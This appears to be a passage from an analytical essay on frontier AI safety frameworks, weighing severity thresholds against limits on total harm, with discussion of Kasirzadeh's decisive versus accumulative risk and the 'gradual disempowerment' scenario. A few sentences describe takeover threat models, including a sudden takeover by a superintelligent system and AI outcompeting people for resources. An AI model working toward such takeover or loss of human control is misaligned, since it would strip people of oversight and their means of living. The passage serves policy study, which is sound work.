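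Such a limit can apply either to a single event or to a year's total. A limit of "less than a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of an event that kills 1,000 people" would exclude the rare disaster, which is ten times as likely as the limit allows and kills more people, but would allow the scattered deaths. A limit of "fewer than 100 expected deaths a year" would exclude the scattered deaths but allow the rare disaster. To catch both, a developer would need two limits, or a curve that started at one death together with a cap on its sum.

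*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposed that a developer first decide how much risk it will tolerate, preferably in numbers, and then translate that into measurable signs of dangerous capability and of working safeguards. This would make it possible to check whether the safeguards match the stated tolerance. Small harms would count only if the developer set its tolerance as a limit on total harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman et al., 2025) included discrimination and socioeconomic disruption alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but it treated these risks separately and did not propose one limit on their total.

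Work on cybercrime comes closest to counting total harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett and colleagues estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Multiplying these estimates gives a yearly loss. For example, 500 criminals who each make 40 attempts a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and take $1 million on each success would cause 1,000 incidents and $1 billion in losses. A rule that applies to each incident separately would not count that total. The method still depends on expert judgement for most of its inputs, and it only estimates the loss, so someone else must decide what loss is too high.

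For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used estimates of expected harm to decide which weapons scenarios mattered most, but warned that the estimates were highly uncertain because there was so little historical data. It didn't attempt such estimates for automated AI research because it considered the dangers too abstract and new. Neither its April 2026 framework nor OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework sets an annual limit on expected deaths or expected loss.

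## Arguments over whether frameworks should cover widespread harm

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write their own framework, so either company could add a limit on total harm at any time. People who study these frameworks disagree about whether the companies should, partly because they disagree about how much scattered harm matters and partly because they disagree about who should deal with it.

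### The case for a high bar

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. This argument is strongest for disasters that have never happened. OpenAI warns that spreading the ability to create dangerous new pathogens could cause millions of deaths. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of two million deaths amounts to 2,000 expected deaths, but nobody complains or sues beforehand, so a company that set its priorities by the problems its users report would never address the risk.

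However, the argument that attention should be proportional to the size of a harm supports a sliding scale better than a cut-off. On a proportional scale, 2,000 scattered deaths would get as much attention as 2,000 deaths in one attack, and 1,000 deaths would get half as much. OpenAI can reply that its other safety work covers smaller harms. The shares of staff and computing power that go to that work would help show whether it is enough, but the company doesn't appear to publish those figures.

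The Frontier Model Forum's argument relies more on speed. It argues that the worst risks could take effect immediately or be irreversible, and usually give developers too little warning to respond. Developers can often manage ordinary risks by correcting the fault after a first accident, but an engineered pandemic may be catastrophic the first time it happens, so they have to take precautions before releasing a model.

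This is the best reason for treating such risks differently, but widespread harm can also happen quickly. A developer can send a faulty update to hundreds of millions of people in a day, and Grok posted more than a million sexualised images in just over a week. Speed also mainly affects when a developer should act, so a slower harm may still need a limit.

The Forum adds that countries broadly agree about extreme risks, while culture may affect how people see other risks. This is a good reason to keep disputes about political speech out of a framework, but a weaker one for leaving out fraud or preventable deaths, which hardly any society accepts.

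Another argument for a high threshold is that institutions can learn from small harms as they occur. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer can correct it, a court can examine the conversation, and a regulator can write a rule that addresses what went wrong. Rules written in advance to cover every small harm would often miss the problems that actually arise.

How well product teams and courts can limit widespread harm depends on how soon somebody notices it, and courts usually take longer. If a fault kills 20 people a week and the company finds it in four weeks, about 80 people die before the company can act. If finding it takes two years, about 2,080 die, which reaches the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

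A framework that covered every harm could also become less effective at stopping releases. No developer could apply OpenAI's Critical-level rule, which halts further development, to bad advice, because all models sometimes give it. OpenAI's updated GPT-5 still failed in 9 per cent of the company's difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but blocking the update would have left users with a worse model. Under such a framework, staff would soon get used to granting exceptions, and might then grant them for weapons risks too.

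Narrow frameworks have had some effect in practice. The Free Press Journal reported that in August 2026, amid concern about Astra's cyber capabilities and the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. But a narrow scope doesn't guarantee that a company will stop. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released one. The framework is more restrictive than that, since OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

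The concern that covering more harms would weaken a framework's commitments applies mainly to frameworks that require the developer to stop work over every covered harm. A developer could promise to halt work if a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but only to investigate and report a pattern of bad advice.

### Kasirzadeh's criticism of the figures

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has made two arguments that bear on the high bar. The first, in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), is that nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a developer has to infer it from test results, much as a court might infer the risk of reoffending from a criminal record. The inference should be valid, meaning that it reflects the risk it is meant to measure, and reliable, meaning that different assessors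 reach the same answer.

Kasirzadeh examined Anthropic's first policy and found no rigorous justification for its casualty and damage figures. She asks why the threshold shouldn't be 10,000 deaths, or 100,000. Whoever sets it also has some power to define what a life is worth, and a company could argue for a higher figure so that its own model fell into a lower risk level. The Frontier Model Forum's report gives her some support, since it describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, roughly a tenth of the figure that OpenAI, a Forum member, uses.

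She also thinks the policy was wrong to assess one model at a time and to count only devastation that a model "directly caused". Several models could each fall below the threshold but exceed it together. AI could also contribute to devastation indirectly, for example by setting off an arms race between countries.

A defender could answer that any cutoff on a continuous scale is somewhat arbitrary, including the British government's 1,000 deaths. The number may also matter less than Kasirzadeh fears. OpenAI uses nearly the same capability thresholds under its 50-death definition as under its definition of severe harm, so a higher figure would not obviously exempt a model from testing.

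A broader definition would create its own measurement problems. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact and building tools to trace long causal chains, but she warns against relying on the simulations alone and acknowledges that indirect effects would be hard to predict far ahead. Including those effects might make a framework more valid, because it would cover more of the real risk, but less reliable, because assessors would have more to disagree about.

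Parts of her analysis are out of date now that Anthropic has rewritten its policy, but her complaint about the numbers still applies to OpenAI and California.

### Whether small harms can lead to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh also argues that leaving out smaller harms could mean missing a route to the disasters that frameworks are meant to prevent. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

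She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is widespread, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this argument, the harms add up and also make society less able to withstand a shock. Suppose a severe shock comes once every 50 years on average, and a healthy society has a 1-in-1,000 chance of collapsing each time. The annual risk of collapse is then 1 in 50,000. If accumulated damage raises the chance of collapse to 1 in 50, the annual risk becomes 1 in 2,500, or 20 times as high. A count of deaths might not reflect any of this increase until the shock came.

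The main objection Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the rapid spread of COVID-19 and the disruption it caused. The pandemic is evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but also that a closely connected world can get through a disaster that kills millions of people. Her scenario makes an accumulative catastrophe conceivable, but she doesn't estimate how likely one is.

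A defender of narrow frameworks could add that the final event in her scenario is a large cyberattack, which frameworks already cover. Preventing the attack would help, but a society in that condition might still collapse after a war, a financial crisis or a natural disaster.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how AI could cause widespread harm without a sudden shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US GDP, consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent of it, and governments need taxpayers and officials. If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, organisations that keep people in charge will lose out to competitors that don't. People could still vote and shop, but they would have less and less influence over what happens.

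Attempts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. For example, if a government supports everyone who has lost their income to AI, those people rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. This can happen even if no AI system disobeys anyone or seeks power. In the milder version, people lose control of the economy but keep their wealth and may even grow richer. In the extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs.

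The milder version would not meet a severity threshold set in deaths or dollars, because nobody need die and GDP could rise throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The criticism seems stronger against scenarios with years of economic instability, which would probably slow investment in AI, than against one in which the economy thrives.

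Even if the argument is right, a developer's framework may be the wrong place to address such harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a problem that no single agent or event causes. Much of the response would therefore have to come later, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

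The proposals from Kulveit and colleagues mostly fit that view. They include progressive taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, and new statistics such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that companies would have strong incentives to get around limits on AI, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They also leave open where the tipping points are. Lowering a casualty threshold from 2,000 deaths to 50 would do almost nothing to reduce this danger. Developers could still supply useful data, such as how much money their agents spend without supervision.

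### Attention and the work of safety teams

Other critics say that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is already doing. *Nature* argued in a June 2023 editorial that such talk suited technology companies and hindered regulation of present harms.

Experiments on the public have not supported the idea that attention to catastrophic risk makes people less concerned about immediate harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. These results may not carry over to companies, because a safety team has a fixed number of staff to divide between the two kinds of harm.

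Laboratory staff have said little publicly about the high bar itself. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), Jan Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of building shiny products. Leike led a safety team at OpenAI until 2024, when he left for Anthropic, a competitor. He was responding to a report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. He criticised OpenAI's commercial priorities, which could take resources from work on either kind of harm.

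OpenAI denied disbanding its Preparedness team. It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Those are the three areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks. Because the statement was about the Preparedness team, it doesn't show that nobody at OpenAI handles everyday harms. Andrea Vallone headed a separate model policy team and led research on how models should respond to emotional reliance and mental distress, until she left at the end of 2025.

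OpenAI makes a similar separation in its policy work. Its public policy agenda, published in June, lists youth safety and frontier model safety under different headings and puts deepfakes in another section, on resilience (OpenAI, 2026). Dividing the work makes sense, because an expert on pathogens may have little to offer on conversations about self-harm. But the teams may all miss a pattern that spans their areas. TNW raised that concern about catastrophic risk, but also noted that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten.

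Collman, Rogero and Brewer, writing from outside the companies, criticise what frameworks cover more directly in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They object that developers guard against a list of identified risks without estimating the total risk. They criticise Anthropic's March 2025 policy for leaving persuasion out of its commitments on the grounds that the company didn't yet understand it well enough. They argue that Anthropic would have needed a reason such as an estimate that the risk was below some percentage.

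A company could reply that any such estimate would be little more than a guess. Collman and colleagues think the company should publish it anyway, state the uncertainty, and update the estimate as knowledge improves. Publishing estimates might not shift attention towards present harm, because a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people comes to 800,000 expected deaths, far more than the 5,000 in the earlier example of bad medical advice.

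### A lower tier with lighter duties

A developer could compromise between a high severity threshold and a framework that covers everything by adding a second tier with a lower threshold and lighter duties. Those duties might resemble the ones OpenAI sets itself for its Research Categories. For each category, the company promises to develop its threat models, improve its measurements and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Google DeepMind's tier for harm that is "significant but not severe" is another precedent, although it covers only some risks.

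To decide whether bad medical advice belongs in the lower tier, a developer would need to measure how often the model fails in realistic conversations, how many people have such conversations, and how often a failure leads to injury. The developer could estimate the failure rate by testing and take the number of conversations from its own records. The injury rate would be much harder to get, because the developer usually doesn't know what users do after the conversation.

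A company could game this lower tier by testing the model on easy conversations. It could also split one problem into several, such as advice on medicines, eating disorders and heart symptoms, so that each seemed too small to include. Or it could move an inconvenient risk down from the higher tier and leave it there. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its Research Categories in 2025, although a nuclear attack could kill thousands. It had reasonable grounds, including the difficulty of studying nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. But the move shows that a lower tier can end up holding risks that are hard to study as well as risks that are small. Requiring companies to reconsider each risk by a deadline and publish their reasons would make it harder to leave risks there indefinitely.

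### A duty to publish totals

A developer could instead publish regular figures on known harms, without promising to act when they reach a particular level. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, argued in The New York Times in October 2025 that the company should report such figures on a consistent schedule. OpenAI had just released its estimates of mental distress among ChatGPT users, and Adler objected that it gave no comparison with earlier months.

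A useful report would need to give the numbers of users, flagged conversations and investigated injuries, along with the detector's error rate. Definitions would also need to stay the same from one report to the next.

A company that can choose between reporting a rate and a total can truthfully report whichever looks better. Suppose the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning fell from 0.15 to 0.10 per cent while weekly users doubled from 800 million to 1.6 billion. The rate would have fallen by a third, even though the number of people showing those signs had risen from 1.2 million to 1.6 million. The duty should therefore require both figures.

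Companies would also have an incentive not to look hard for distress, because the one with the best detector would report the most. An outside auditor could run the same test conversations through every company's detector and publish how many each missed.

### A count that triggers a review

A stronger version would require a review once the number of cases of a known harm passed a stated threshold. American product safety law already has a rule like this. A manufacturer must report a consumer product model to the Consumer Product Safety Commission if at least three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries involving that model end in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. The injuries themselves can happen years apart and in different states.

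For AI, the hardest thing to measure would be how much the model contributed to each case. In the earlier calculation, about 108,000 users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If 1 in 1,000 of those deaths led a family to report the chatbot, there would be 108 reports. A trigger set at 50 reports would go off every year, whether the chatbot was dangerous, harmless or helpful.

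A better trigger would count cases where an investigator found that the model had broken a stated safety rule and that its answer could plausibly have contributed to the injury. Some of the deaths it counted would have happened anyway. But a false alarm would lead only to an investigation of whether the cases shared a fault, so it would matter less than under a rule that stopped releases.

Under the product safety rule, a manufacturer can avoid reaching the count by delaying a settlement until the next two-year period begins. An AI developer could restart the count by releasing a new version every few months, so the count would have to carry over to a model's successors. A developer that investigated its own cases could also confirm very few of them. Kasirzadeh suggests tying a developer's financial obligations to how accurately it classifies catastrophic risk. A similar rule could penalize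 a developer if an outside investigator later found cases it should have counted.

### Values and institutions

Some of the disagreement is about values. A person who counts every death equally will see little difference between 2,000 deaths in one attack and 2,000 in separate homes. Someone else may consider the attack much worse because it could also overwhelm hospitals, spread fear or bring down a government. People also differ on how much weight to give a very small chance of extinction. Even with better data on how large these effects are likely to be, people could still disagree about how much they matter.

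The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers should not settle such questions alone, and says that decisions about acceptable risk need public discussion and suitable governance. Kasirzadeh similarly proposes international working groups that include ethicists and economists. For now, the Forum's members choose their own severity thresholds. They can fairly say that they need some threshold until governments provide one, but this doesn't explain why it should be as high as OpenAI's.

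Who should act is a separate question from how to weigh deaths. Someone who counts every death equally might still want a health agency to handle bad medical advice, because an agency can get access to death records and hospital data. But only developers have the conversations, so even someone who thinks large disasters are much worse might want developers to track scattered deaths. Detecting a small increase in deaths would probably require combining the two sources, which neither a developer nor an agency could do without legal authority and strong privacy protections.
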